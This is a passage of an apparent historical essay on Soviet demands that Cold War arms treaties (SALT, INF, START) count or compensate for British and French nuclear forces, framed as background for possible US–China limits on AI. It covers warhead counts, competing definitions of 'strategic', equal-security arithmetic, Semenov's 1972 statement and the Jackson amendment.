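# Soviet demands to count British and French nuclear forces in arms control, and what they suggest for US–China limits on AI

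## Two negotiators and four arsenals

Between 1969 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a series of agreements to limit their nuclear weapons. Britain and France, both American allies, took no part in the negotiations, and no agreement covered the nuclear missiles they aimed at the Soviet Union. These British and French weapons are called *third-country forces* because neither state was a party to the treaties. From the first talks onwards, Soviet negotiators asked that the treaties either count them on the Western side or allow the Soviet Union extra weapons to make up for them, known as *compensation*. The United States and its two allies refused both requests, and Russia has since revived the dispute. The dispute also bears on whether the United States and China could agree to limit advanced AI while other countries, many of them American allies, went on building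 it.

Two-sided treaties normally leave out third states, but here the third states' missiles threatened one of the two parties, the Soviet Union, and nobody else. Per Berg saw little doubt on that point in his chapter on these forces in *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1983), the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Both governments planned against the Soviet Union, with two exceptions. French officials had talked of a defence in all directions but dropped the idea in 1969, and a British white paper of 1965 had mentioned China. The British and French forces were also small. By SIPRI's count, they could together deliver about 300 warheads with their long-range missiles and bombers in the early 1980s, when the two superpowers had more than 18,000 between them.

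### The talks

SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, dealt mainly with weapons that could reach one superpower from the other. The INF talks, on intermediate-range nuclear forces, dealt with missiles that could reach across Europe. START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, returned to intercontinental weapons and was meant to reduce their numbers.

- November 1969: SALT opens in Helsinki.
- May 1972: the two governments sign the SALT I Interim Agreement.
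- November 1974: President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agree at Vladivostok on the outline of a second treaty.
- June 1979: the two governments sign SALT II.
- December 1979: NATO decides to station new American missiles in Western Europe and to offer talks about them.
- November 1981: the INF negotiations open in Geneva.
- June 1982: START opens.
- November 1983: the first of the new American missiles arrive and the INF talks break off.
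- March 1985: talks on both classes of weapon resume.
- December 1987: the two governments sign the INF treaty.
- July 1991: they sign the START treaty.

Accounts differ on when the INF talks began. Martins's *The Euromissile crisis* gives November 1981. *Arms control and British and French nuclear forces* (Schroeder 1987), a thesis by an American naval officer, gives October 1980, when the two sides held a short preliminary round.

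### Units of counting

The treaties of the 1970s mostly counted *launchers*, the silos, submarine tubes and vehicles that fire missiles. Each side could check the other's number because satellites can photograph silos and submarines. Satellites can't show how many *warheads*, or explosive devices, a missile carries under its nose cone. A *ceiling* is the highest number of counted items that a treaty allows a party.

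One missile can carry several warheads. If they spread over a single target area, the missile has multiple re-entry vehicles (MRVs). If each can go to its own target, it has multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). An MRV missile with three warheads can devastate more of one city, while a MIRV missile with three can strike three cities. The size of the British and French force depended greatly on whether such an MRV missile counted as one warhead or as three. For the force that the two countries expected to have by 1985, SIPRI counted 178 warheads under the first rule and at least 386 under the second.

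Most of the British and French missiles were submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Submarines at sea are hard to find, so a small nuclear power can expect some of its missiles to survive a surprise attack. Relying on submarines also sets a minimum size for the force. According to SIPRI, supporters of such a force argue that a country needs at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times. Three boats might just manage that, with very little margin for accidents, and Britain built four.

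Soviet negotiators complained separately about American *forward-based systems*, which were nuclear weapons, mostly aircraft, in or near Europe and within reach of Soviet territory. The United States could agree to limit those weapons, but it could not limit British and French missiles, because Britain and France were not parties to the treaty.

How much British and French forces mattered depended partly on the treaty's ceiling. A hundred uncounted missiles equal 5 per cent of a ceiling of 2,000 but 50 per cent of a ceiling of 200. The *third-party share* is the uncounted forces of third countries divided by the ceiling that each treaty party accepts. Lowering the ceiling can raise this share even if Britain and France build nothing.

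### The British and French forces

In 1972 Britain had a much larger missile submarine force than France. Its four Resolution-class boats had entered service between 1967 and 1969, each with 16 American Polaris missiles. France had one missile submarine in service, *Le Redoutable*, and three more under construction. By 1983 France had five missile submarines and more missiles than Britain.

The table covers submarines only and counts every warhead separately, whether or not it can go to its own target. The 1972 missile numbers follow from the service-entry dates SIPRI lists. The warhead plans for the 1990s come from Schroeder.

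| Force | Submarines | Missiles | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1972 | 4 | 64 | 192 |
| Britain, 1983 | 4 | 64 | 128 to 192 |
| Britain, plan for the 1990s | 4 | 64 | up to 512 |
| France, 1972 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| France, 1983 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| France, plan for the mid-1990s | 7 | 112 | 592 |

The British figure for 1983 is a range because nobody outside the government knew the number. Polaris missiles at first carried three 200-kiloton warheads each. From 1982 the Royal Navy replaced these with Chevaline, a British system designed to get past the missile defences around Moscow. Schroeder gives Chevaline two warheads per missile. SIPRI thought three more likely, and mentioned an older, often quoted estimate of six. A Soviet statement circulated by the United Nations in 1983 gave a high figure of more than 400 warheads on British and French missiles combined. France had 98, including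 those on land-based missiles, so the Soviet total would require nearly five on each British missile.

The missile count was much less open to dispute. In the INF talks Moscow used a figure of 162 British and French missiles, and the entries in SIPRI's inventory add up to the same total: 64 Polaris on British submarines, 80 M-20 missiles on French submarines, and 18 S-3 missiles in silos on the Plateau d'Albion in southern France. This breakdown comes from SIPRI's figures rather than from a Soviet list. In his speech of December 1982, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov gave no number but offered to keep only as many missiles in Europe as Britain and France had. The Novosti press agency published the speech as Andropov (1983), in *Sixtieth Anniversary of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Time's *Communists* gave the number as 162. The day after the speech, Lord Belstead, answering for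 the British government in the House of Lords, took Andropov to mean the two countries' "independent strategic missile forces" (Hansard, 1982).

Britain and France also had bombers. Schroeder cites a Soviet estimate of 255 British and French medium-range missiles and aircraft, which implies 93 aircraft in addition to the 162 missiles. A sixth French submarine, due in 1985, would add 16 missiles and raise the missile total to 178.

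British plans for the 1990s multiplied the number of warheads but barely changed the number of missiles. Britain had decided to replace Polaris with the American Trident II, on four new submarines with 16 missiles each. At eight warheads per missile, the new force would carry 4 × 16 × 8 = 512 warheads, compared with 128 for the Chevaline force by Schroeder's count. She adds that about 384 would be available at any one time, since one submarine would usually be out of action.

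Even the figure of 512 warheads depended on a British promise. Each Trident II missile could carry up to 14 warheads, but the government said it would not go beyond the eight it had planned for Trident I. It hinted that it might reconsider if Soviet missile defences improved. John Nott, the defence secretary, declined to reveal how many missiles or warheads Britain would buy, arguing that secrecy helps deterrence. Secrecy may help deterrence, but it also makes an arsenal hard to count. SIPRI reasoned that Soviet planners would have to assume the worst case of 64 missiles with 14 warheads each, or 896 independently targetable warheads, whereas the existing force could cover only 64 separate targets.

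France planned a similar increase. Its M-4 missile carried six warheads instead of one. The French navy meant to put the M-4 or a successor on six submarines and leave the old single-warhead missiles on *le Redoutable* until that boat retired. That would give France 96 missiles with six warheads each and 16 with one, or 592 warheads. The British and French plans together would raise the two countries' submarine missiles from 144 to 176, about a fifth, and their warheads from roughly 200 to 1,100, about fivefold. Counting only launchers would have made this look like a modest modernisation.

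Neither count is a good measure of destructive power. Analysts instead use *equivalent megatonnage*. They raise each warhead's yield in megatons to the power 2/3 and add up the results, because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield. SIPRI puts the British and French long-range forces of the early 1980s at about 170 equivalent megatons. The 98 French missile warheads, at one megaton each, contribute 98. The 192 British warheads, at 0.2 megatons each, contribute about 66, and French bombers account for the rest. France therefore had more destructive power than Britain, with about half as many missile warheads.

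In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had used a standard of about 400 such units, delivered on target, for destroying the Soviet Union as a functioning society. Britain and France together had less than half of that, even before any losses. French strategists thought they could manage with less because their doctrine, deterrence of the strong by the weak, required France only to threaten more damage than the Soviet Union could hope to gain by conquering or destroying it.

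### Britain inside NATO's plans, France outside its command

Britain came to rely on American missiles after giving up on its own. In the 1950s its deterrent consisted of Royal Air Force bombers, which Soviet air defences increasingly threatened. *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025), a report for the Moscow think tank PIR Center, recounts that the government began work on a land-based missile, Blue Streak, but cancelled it in 1960 for fear that a Soviet first strike would destroy it on the ground. At Nassau in December 1962 the United States agreed to sell Britain the Polaris missile. Britain built the submarines and designed the warheads. Under the same agreement it assigned the force to NATO, for use under alliance plans except where the British government decided that "supreme national interests are at stake". This exception is large because, as SIPRI notes, a government would hardly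 consider using nuclear weapons in any other case. American planners at Strategic Air Command allocated the NATO targets, but Britain kept a separate set and retained the decision to fire. Ministers argued that this gave the West a second centre of decision, so a Soviet leader who expected the Americans to hold back would still have to worry about Britain.

France developed its own missiles and kept them out of alliance planning. President Charles de Gaulle and many other French leaders did not believe that the United States would risk its own territory to avenge an attack on France. In 1966 France withdrew from NATO's integrated military structure, though it stayed in the alliance. *Force Comparisons* (2023), an online copy of a Cold War tally of NATO and Warsaw Pact strength, therefore omits French forces. France also spread its weapons more widely than Britain did, over submarines, bombers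 and silos. The 18 missiles in the silos were vulnerable, but French strategists saw an advantage in this. Schroeder quotes an estimate that an attacker would need some 20 megatons to destroy the site, and an attack on that scale would reveal the attacker's intentions and justify a reply from the submarines. Allied commanders had no say in any of this. France nevertheless took part in the June 1974 meeting in Ottawa where the North Atlantic Council declared that the British and French forces were "capable of playing a deterrent role of their own" and added to the alliance's overall deterrence.

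## Why Moscow wanted the forces counted and why the West refused

When SALT opened, Soviet negotiators proposed to call a weapon *strategic* if it could strike the territory of either superpower. By that test a missile on a British submarine was strategic, and so was an American bomber based in West Germany. A Soviet missile aimed at Paris was not. The Soviet case for counting British and French forces started from this definition:

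1. A weapon is strategic if it can hit the territory of a superpower.
2. British and French weapons can hit the Soviet Union, and nobody expects Britain or France to fire them at the United States.
3. Britain, France and the United States belong to one alliance.
4. The Soviet Union is entitled to *equal security*, which means forces that balance those of all its nuclear adversaries together.

A treaty with equal American and Soviet totals therefore leaves the Soviet Union outnumbered by the size of the British and French forces.

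Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, stated the alliance premise bluntly in April 1983, calling the British and French missiles "part of the common forces of the North Atlantic alliance". Moscow's argument depended mostly on the fourth premise, equal security. Schroeder reconstructs it largely from *Equal Security*, a book by the Soviet writer V. K. Sobakin, who treated the principle as settled international law. Sobakin traced it to a joint Soviet-American statement of 1961, which said that "no state or group of states" should gain a military advantage through disarmament. The communiqué that followed the signing of SALT I in May 1972 also mentioned equal security. American officials had therefore accepted the phrase, but they never accepted the calculation that Moscow based on it.

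Sobakin also drew on Charles Gellner of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Gellner had explained that equal security might require some departure from strict numerical equality, because other nuclear-armed countries were enemies of the Soviet Union but not of the United States. On this reasoning, Moscow could claim forces equal to those of the United States, Britain, France and China combined. China was not in NATO, so this wider claim doesn't depend on the other countries being American allies. The United States would have to accept a smaller force than the Soviet Union partly because Moscow had quarrelled with Beijing. Schroeder objected that the Soviet Union had made these enemies by its own aggression. Her objection concerns who deserves extra weapons, but a Soviet planner would have faced the same number of missiles whoever was to blame.

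### Two meanings of "strategic"

The United States wanted to define strategic weapons by their range. An agreed statement attached to the SALT I Interim Agreement set the threshold at the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. SALT II set it at 5,500 kilometres.

Each government had proposed a definition that suited it. The Soviet definition included American aircraft in Europe but excluded Soviet missiles that could hit only America's allies. The American definition excluded both. A range limit applies equally to both countries on paper, but its effect depends on geography. A missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres could hit Soviet cities from Western Europe, but from the western Soviet Union it could hit Paris and not Washington. Leonid Brezhnev made a similar point in a 1981 interview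 with the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, comparing Soviet concern about nuclear weapons in Europe with the American response to Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Lord Jenkins of Putney put the Soviet view to the British government in April 1983. He suggested that the Americans could distinguish between strategic and intermediate weapons because only the strategic ones could reach them, whereas every NATO weapon of intermediate range could reach the Soviet Union. Lord Belstead replied for the government that the two superpowers had agreed the definitions in the SALT treaties (Hansard, 1983). Belstead was right about the treaties, but an agreed definition doesn't settle whether the distinction could mean anything to Moscow, which was what Jenkins had asked.

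The treaties applied the range test only to land-based missiles and counted submarine missiles whatever their range, since a submarine can carry a short-range missile close to its target. François Mitterrand, the French president, relied on this rule when he explained French policy on television on 16 November 1983 (*Déclaration de François Mitterrand sur la crise des euromissiles*). He put the range of French submarine missiles at 3,500 to 4,000 kilometres, well under the SALT II threshold, but still called them strategic, in line with what the Americans and Russians had agreed.

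The American definition gave fairly good grounds for not counting 144 of the 162 British and French missiles, but rather poor grounds for leaving out the 18 in silos on the Plateau d'Albion. Those 18 were land-based and could not cross the Atlantic, and Schroeder classes them as intermediate-range missiles. Mitterrand maintained that France had no intermediate force, then conceded that the 18 were a borderline case because they could reach Soviet soil from France.

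### The Western replies and the Soviet answers

In August 1983 Yuri Andropov wrote to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, to ask for her help in reaching an INF agreement. Her reply of 27 September summarized the British case. British missiles were strategic, Thatcher (1983) wrote, as the Soviet Union had acknowledged during SALT, so they had "no place in negotiations on intermediate range weapons".

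Soviet negotiators had treated the British and French forces as strategic throughout SALT, but soon after the INF talks started they began to call them medium-range weapons of the European theatre. Sobakin cited a report of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a West German defence white paper of 1979 in support of the new label. Schroeder found no such description in the white paper, and the closest she found in the Senate report was a discussion of the forces under the heading of theatre weapons. In her view, the relabelling gave Moscow a demand it could make in any set of talks.

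The British government used its own label, "strategic," just as selectively. On 1 February 1983 Peter Blaker, the armed forces minister, told the House of Commons that British and French missiles were strategic and therefore outside the INF talks. When Denzil Davies, a Labour member, asked whether they would then be included in START, the talks on strategic weapons, Blaker answered, "No, Sir" (Hansard, 1983). If the missiles' strategic status had been the real objection, START would have been the right place for them, so the British government had other reasons for refusing.

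Britain and France both said that they alone controlled their missiles. Mitterrand said on television that the centrepiece of French deterrence was the head of state, "c'est moi", and that everything else was inert material until he decided. Soviet writers thought the two countries' alignment with NATO mattered more than who controlled the missiles. As evidence, Sobakin quoted Francis Pym, a British minister, who had called the British deterrent an integral part of NATO's forces, and Charles Hernu, the French defence minister, who had said that France observed all the rules of the alliance. Sobakin believed that France was deliberately vague about what it would do in a war.

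The British and French claim of independence had a weakness, because both governments also argued that independence made the whole alliance safer. Martins describes how Britain made the case for a second centre of decision to its partners in the Western European Union, a defence grouping. Mitterrand told the West German parliament on 20 January 1983 that French independence increased a potential aggressor's uncertainty (Mitterrand 1983, *Extracts from the Statement by Mr. François Mitterrand*). If a separate decision to fire gave Moscow more to fear, Moscow had good reason to include the missiles when it assessed the forces it faced. But that didn't justify counting them as American, because Washington could neither fire nor scrap them.

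Andropov tried to get around the problem of ownership. In his letter, Andropov (1983) asked only that the talks take British forces into account "as a real quantity", with no obligations for Britain, and wrote that this could not harm British interests. Britain would indeed not have had to give up any missiles, but each British or French weapon would have reduced the number the United States could station in Europe. Schroeder points out that a Soviet right to match British and French warheads would also have let Moscow justify adding its own whenever the two countries modernised, which both were about to do on a large scale.

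Mitterrand refused to have French forces counted in a treaty between other countries. He said on television that France was not at Geneva and had neither received nor sought an invitation. He objected that two foreign countries would be deciding what happened to French submarines in talks that excluded their own. If the negotiators froze France's 98 warheads, he said, it would have only its conventional army left, while each superpower kept about 9,000 warheads. He overstated the danger, since a freeze would have left France with those 98 warheads. But it would have seriously constrained France by stopping its programme to put six warheads on each new missile.

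**Size.** Thatcher told Andropov that the British deterrent was a weapon of last resort, the minimum that could deter, and less than 3 per cent of the size of the Soviet strategic missile and bomber force. Richard Luce, a Foreign Office minister, gave the same percentage in December, according to Hansard (1983), and added that for Britain to bargain over cuts with a superpower would be "quite wrong, as things stand". Sobakin replied by loosely quoting a British defence paper of 1980. The passage conceded that the British and French forces might look modest beside those of the superpowers, but said that the losses they could inflict were colossal in absolute terms.

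Both descriptions were accurate. A force that could destroy several dozen cities was small next to the Soviet arsenal but far too large for a Soviet government to ignore. Thatcher's percentage also covered only Britain, and adding France's 98 missiles to Britain's 64 more than doubles it.

The small size of the British and French forces was a better reason for London and Paris to refuse to bargain than for Moscow not to care. Mitterrand used it to justify refusing when he spoke in Bonn. A superpower that scrapped all its medium-range missiles would still have thousands of others, he said, but France would lose a decisive part of its deterrent, and below a certain threshold the deterrent would cease to exist. He called this a difference in kind. A superpower that cut its warheads by a third, from 9,000 to 6,000, could still destroy its opponent, but a one-third cut might leave Britain unable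 to keep a submarine at sea all year.

**American missiles in Europe.** The INF talks concerned the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States, and the new American missiles NATO planned to deploy in response. Moscow argued that British and French forces already balanced the SS-20s, so any new American missile would upset the balance. Thatcher replied that the West could not accept a Soviet monopoly on missiles of this range, with the Americans barred from deploying any.

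The quarrel was partly about West Germany and the other allies without nuclear weapons. A French missile could threaten Moscow much as an American one could, but it came with no promise to defend West Germany. Asked in an interview whether the French force might protect France's neighbours, Mitterrand said that it served to defend French territory, national survival and vital interests, and that the president would judge what those were. Roy Dean, a former British official whom Schroeder quotes, said that Britain had never claimed to protect its allies in this way either. Blaker told the Commons that the new missiles were there to demonstrate the American commitment. Trading SS-20s against British and French missiles might have evened out the threat to the Soviet Union, but it would not have given the West Germans that commitment. France also had reason to refuse because, according to Robbin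 Laird, an analyst whom Schroeder cites, entering its forces in such a balance would have implied a wider French nuclear role than defending its own vital interests.

Laird also reports that the French saw the demand as a claim to superiority. If the Soviet Union had as many weapons as the United States, Britain and France combined, it would have more than the United States and vastly more than Britain or France. Soviet writers would answer that the comparison must include everyone who might fire at the Soviet Union. The combined total matters in a war against the whole alliance, but in a crisis with only one member, the Soviet Union would have more weapons than its opponent.

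### British and French terms for joining talks

Neither government ruled out ever negotiating. Thatcher wrote that Britain would want to review its position and consider how it could contribute if the superpowers very substantially reduced their strategic arsenals and Soviet defences had not changed significantly. Britain's 1986 defence white paper repeated this almost word for word.

Mitterrand asked for more. He had set out his conditions at the United Nations in September 1983 and repeated them on television:

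- The United States and the Soviet Union must reduce their arsenals of about 9,000 warheads each considerably.
- Governments must lower the level of conventional forces, in which he saw a considerable Soviet superiority.
- They must ban biological and chemical weapons by mutual agreement.
- They must end the search for anti-submarine, anti-missile and anti-satellite weapons.

He admitted that these would be hard to meet. He noted that China had offered to talk once the superpowers had cut their forces by half, but he declined to adopt that figure. Neither he nor Thatcher named a number, which left each government free to decide when the cuts were deep enough. Even if the superpowers had halved their arsenals, France's 98 warheads would have equalled only about 2.2 per cent of 4,500, up from 1.1 per cent of 9,000.

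Both countries set the condition about missile defence because their forces were small. A Soviet defence that could stop 100 warheads would stop about 1 per cent of the United States' 9,000, but all of France's.

These terms also clashed with Moscow's on timing. In the INF talks, the Soviet Union offered deep cuts on condition that British and French forces were counted from the start. Britain and France would not discuss being counted until strategic arsenals had been cut deeply.

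### The third-party share

If *L* is each party's ceiling and *g* is the number of third-country weapons on one side, the third-country share is *g*/*L*. This share differs greatly between two Cold War ceilings. At Vladivostok in 1974, Ford and Brezhnev settled on 2,400 launchers for each side. In the INF talks, the Soviet Union proposed reducing each side to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe, with 255 British and French systems counted on the Western side.

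| Third-country weapons counted | *g* | *L* | *g*/*L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine missiles of 1972 | 80 | 2,400 | 3% |
| Missiles of the early 1980s | 162 | 2,400 | 7% |
| Missiles of the early 1980s | 162 | 300 | 54% |
| Missiles and aircraft, Soviet estimate | 255 | 300 | 85% |

The figures of 7 and 85 per cent aren't directly comparable, because the ceiling of 2,400 covered intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, while the 300 covered medium-range missiles and aircraft. The 162 missiles also come from a later count, and the two countries had fewer in 1974, the year of the 2,400 ceiling. The middle rows of the table help to separate the causes of the increase. With the same 162 missiles, lowering the ceiling from 2,400 to 300 multiplies the share by eight. Adding 93 aircraft multiplies it again by about 1.6.

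Time called the Soviet arithmetic "utterly phony". It complained that the Soviets gave old British Vulcan bombers the same weight as the Backfire, one of the most capable Soviet aircraft, and counted French land-based missiles as equal to the SS-20, which carried three times as many warheads and flew almost twice as far. The Soviet tally also omitted many Soviet weapons, so the 85 per cent is best read as the share on Moscow's own count.

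A treaty that sets a ceiling of *L* weapons for each party can make room for *g* third-country weapons in two ways. It can count them on the Western side, which leaves the United States with *L* − *g*, or it can compensate the Soviet Union, which then gets *L* + *g*. The gap between the two parties is *g* either way, but the ratios can differ widely. With 162 third-country missiles and a ceiling of 2,400, counting gives 2,400 Soviet weapons against 2,238 American ones, and compensation gives 2,562 against 2,400, a Soviet advantage of about 7 per cent in both cases. With 255 third-country systems and a ceiling of 300, compensation gives 555 against 300, less than two to one, while counting, which Moscow asked for, gives 300 against 45, nearly seven to one.

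The share also bears on Soviet motives. Schroeder concluded that Moscow raised the issue mainly to keep American missiles out of Europe and to divide NATO, and she took the changes of label as evidence. But a Soviet planner with no interest in dividing NATO would still have had reason to worry more about a share of 54 per cent than one of 7. David Adamson, whom she cites, linked Moscow's growing insistence to the size of the British and French forces. During SALT, they had only a small fraction of either superpower's destructive power, but by the 1980s modernisation was about to enlarge them. Both explanations could be true, and the 85 per cent figure can't be used to choose between them, because Soviet negotiators chose both the low ceiling and the items to count.

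### Why two matching claims cannot both be met

Moscow understood equal security to require that the Soviet Union have as many nuclear weapons as the United States, Britain and France combined. The Western governments wanted the Soviet Union and the United States to have equal numbers. Both demands could be met only if Britain and France had no nuclear weapons, so as long as they had any, one side would have to accept less than it claimed.

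The conflict is sharper if both parties demand compensation for third-country forces. Then

*a* = *b* + *g* and *b* = *a* + *g*.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *a* = *a* + 2*g*, which again holds only when *g* is zero. Changing "equal to" to "at least equal to" doesn't help, because the two claims then require 2*g* to be zero or less. Suppose the United States has 2,400 weapons and *g* is 162. The Soviet Union asks for 2,562, the United States then asks for 2,724, and each further demand adds 162 without ever satisfying both sides.

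The United States never claimed compensation for the forces of Britain and France, whose missiles did not threaten it. A nuclear power allied to neither side, as China was, could in principle lead both sides to claim compensation. A two-sided treaty could meet at most one of these claims in full, even if they concerned different countries' forces, because meeting both would require each side to have more weapons than the other.

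The principle of equal security undermines itself if every country can invoke it. Britain faced the Soviet Union as an adversary, so it would have been entitled to an arsenal as large as the Soviet one, which Moscow never suggested.

The algebra treats all weapons as interchangeable, but real forces differ in how many would survive an attack. By the mid-1980s France had six missile submarines with 16 missiles each and, according to Schroeder, kept three on station at all times. After a surprise attack on the ports and the Plateau d'Albion, a Soviet planner would have had to worry about the 48 missiles on those three submarines, out of 114 on submarines and in silos. The planner would also have cared about the missiles' targets. Britain and France had mostly aimed at cities, and the superpowers, in Mitterrand's words, could already destroy each other several times over. At a ceiling of 2,400,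 another 162 missiles would have added little to what American weapons alone could do to Soviet cities, though they would matter much more if the American force were small.

The sum *a* + *g* also assumes that all the weapons would be used in the same war. Because three governments would decide separately, France might hold back its missiles while the Americans and Russians fought, and the sum would then overstate what the Soviet Union faced. France might also fire in a war that Washington was trying to stay out of, and then *g* would matter a great deal whatever the size of *a*. A cautious Soviet planner had to prepare for both cases, and a ceiling on American launchers would not help him predict which to expect.

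## SALT: higher ceilings and an unaccepted Soviet statement

British and French missiles were few compared with the ceilings of the 1970s, and Soviet leaders complained about them but did not let them block an agreement. At first, they seemed more worried about China. When SALT opened in Helsinki in November 1969, Soviet negotiators repeatedly raised the danger of "provocative attacks" by third countries, which might drag both superpowers into a nuclear war. Schroeder takes this account from the memoir of Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator. Soviet complaints about Britain and France mostly concerned weapons that the United States might transfer to them. Smith answered that third-country forces lay outside the talks and that Washington would not harm its allies' interests to get an agreement. He also warned President Richard Nixon in a letter that the issue suited Moscow because it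 could divide the United States from those allies. By Smith's recollection, the Soviet delegation stopped pressing the matter once a comprehensive agreement on offensive weapons began to look unlikely.

The issue arose again when the two governments decided to limit submarines. In April 1972, Leonid Brezhnev gave Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, a paper that proposed a freeze on submarine missiles and took allied submarines into account. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, formally stated much the same position on 17 May, nine days before the signing.

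### The statement of 17 May 1972

The American government published Semenov's statement with the text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972). He said that the Soviet Union agreed to the United States and its NATO allies having a combined total of up to 50 modern missile submarines with up to 800 launchers. Of these, 41 submarines and 656 launchers were American. If the allies exceeded the number of submarines they had in service or under construction when the agreement was signed, the Soviet Union would have the right to "a corresponding increase". Semenov added that these terms only partly made up for a Soviet disadvantage in deploying submarines, and he wanted later talks to deal above all with closing American submarine bases abroad. Zubenko names two of these bases, Rota in Spain and Holy Loch in Scotland, which put American submarines much closer to the Soviet Union than Soviet submarines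 were to the United States.

Subtracting the American figures from Semenov's totals leaves nine allied submarines with 144 launchers, or 16 each. In May 1972, however, Britain and France had only eight submarines between them, in service or under construction. The ninth was presumably one that France had planned but not begun. By 1983 the two countries did have nine submarines and 144 missiles. A ninth submarine would have fitted within Semenov's total of 50, but under his other rule it would also have entitled Moscow to build one more. Washington rejected the whole statement, so nobody had to resolve the contradiction.

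The limits that the two governments actually signed were in a protocol to the agreement, which did not mention Britain or France.

| | Submarines | Launchers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, existing force in 1972 | 41 | 656 |
| United States and allies, Semenov's statement | 50 | 800 |
| United States, agreed limit | 44 | 710 |
| Soviet Union, agreed limit | 62 | 950 |

To reach its limit, each country had to scrap older launchers. Once the United States had 656 submarine launchers and the Soviet Union had 740, each additional one had to replace an older launcher. The United States could add 54 by scrapping old land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union could add 210 by scrapping old missile launchers on land or on older submarines.

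Semenov's totals did not fit the protocol very well either. If the United States had built its full 44 submarines and 710 launchers, the eight allied boats would have brought the Western total to 52 submarines and 838 launchers, more than he was willing to allow. Washington would therefore have given up part of its allowance under the protocol by accepting his statement. A remark by Kissinger to Brezhnev two years later suggests that the conflict mattered little in practice. He mentioned a letter that the Americans had given Moscow "as regards the 54 Titans", which were old land-based missiles. In it, the United States apparently gave a private assurance that it would not trade the Titans for submarine launchers. Without that trade, it would have had exactly the 41 submarines and 656 launchers in Semenov's statement.

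Smith rejected the statement on 24 May, saying that the United States "does not accept the validity of the considerations in that statement". On 26 May, the day of the signing, Semenov repeated his statement and Smith repeated his rejection.

The two delegations attached several kinds of document to the agreement, including *agreed statements*, which their heads initialled to record how both governments read the text, and *unilateral statements*, which recorded only the view of the government that made them. The Americans used unilateral statements too, announcing in one that they would regard mobile land-based intercontinental missiles as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, although Moscow had refused to ban them.

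This procedure let Moscow maintain its claim and Washington reject it without delaying the agreement. If Britain and France had suddenly built many more submarines, the Soviet government could have cited its statement to justify building more of its own or withdrawing from the agreement. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if it judged that its supreme interests were in danger. But the agreement was to last only five years, and a missile submarine takes years to build, so the allies were unlikely to add enough submarines in that time to seriously test the claim.

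### Whether the unequal limits were tacit compensation

The agreed limits let the Soviet Union have 18 more submarines and 240 more submarine launchers than the United States. The nine allied submarines and 144 launchers that Semenov counted would account for half of the submarine gap and 60 per cent of the launcher gap. Eric Grove, a naval analyst whom Schroeder cites, concluded that Washington had allowed the Soviet advantage partly to meet Soviet concerns about British and French submarines. Schroeder points out that other scholars disagree, that the agreement never mentions British or French weapons, and that the United States twice rejected the Soviet statement.

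The American refusal doesn't settle the question, because a government quietly compensating Moscow would also have rejected the claim in public. The limits on land-based missiles are better evidence. According to the official narrative printed with another copy of the *Interim Agreement*, the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles in 1972, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. The agreement froze both numbers. This left the Soviet Union with a lead of 564 launchers on land, more than twice its permitted lead at sea, even though Semenov's statement did not cover land-based missiles. The simplest explanation for both gaps is that the two governments agreed to freeze what they had or were building, and the Soviet Union was building more.

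Washington also had reasons to accept unequal numbers at sea. Schroeder explains that the next American submarine missile would not be ready until after the agreement expired, while Soviet shipyards were building submarines quickly. A freeze would slow the Soviet programme and have little effect on the American one. The agreement also left out bombers, of which the United States had many more, and did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was also ahead.

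Kissinger's 1974 briefing memorandum for President Gerald Ford is also evidence against a deliberate American concession in 1972. By the time he wrote it, Brezhnev had asked for a temporary Soviet advantage to make up for allied submarine missiles. Kissinger told Ford that the main difficulties were the appearance of inequality and "acknowledging the principle of counting Allied forces". He would probably have described the problem differently if he had thought that Washington had already conceded the principle. But he may have been willing to concede it tacitly without acknowledging it in writing. Soviet leaders could see the submarine limits as compensation for the British and French boats, but there is little evidence that the Americans set the limits for that reason.

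Officials in Washington knew the numbers would be hard to defend. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) list the criticisms they expected, including that the agreement ratified Soviet superiority and that the Soviet Union could catch up in multiple warheads while the United States could not catch up in missiles. Critics would also argue that the United States had only its forward-based systems and "allied capabilities" left to bargain with in the next talks.

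### The Jackson amendment

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, led the attack on the unequal limits. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it added his amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The request was not binding, but no president could safely ignore it, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

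The amendment blocked both ways a treaty could make room for third-country forces, counting them on the Western side or compensating Moscow for them, because either would give the United States the lower number. According to Schroeder's summary, Grove thought the amendment ensured that the United States could never again make the kind of concession he saw in the submarine limits.

After the amendment, any compensation would have to be something the totals did not include. For example, a treaty with equal numbers of launchers could still let one country have larger missiles, or leave out an aircraft that the other country wanted to count. The later argument over whether Moscow received compensation in SALT II was about items like these.

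Equal limits also made a single ceiling for all kinds of launcher more practical, because the two forces were built so differently. The Soviet Union relied mainly on land-based missiles, while the United States relied more on submarines and bombers. Under a combined ceiling, each could keep its own mixture. The combined ceiling also made the allied forces look much smaller, though Britain and France had not given up any missiles. The 144 allied launchers in Semenov's total equalled 20 per cent of the American submarine limit of 710, but only 6 per cent of the combined ceiling of 2,400 that Ford and Brezhnev later agreed on.

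### Brezhnev's demand for 200 extra launchers

Talks on a second agreement began in November 1972. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Soviet negotiators again wanted to include American forward-based systems, and the two sides remained far apart on many issues. Secretary of State Kissinger went to Moscow in October 1974 to try to narrow the differences.

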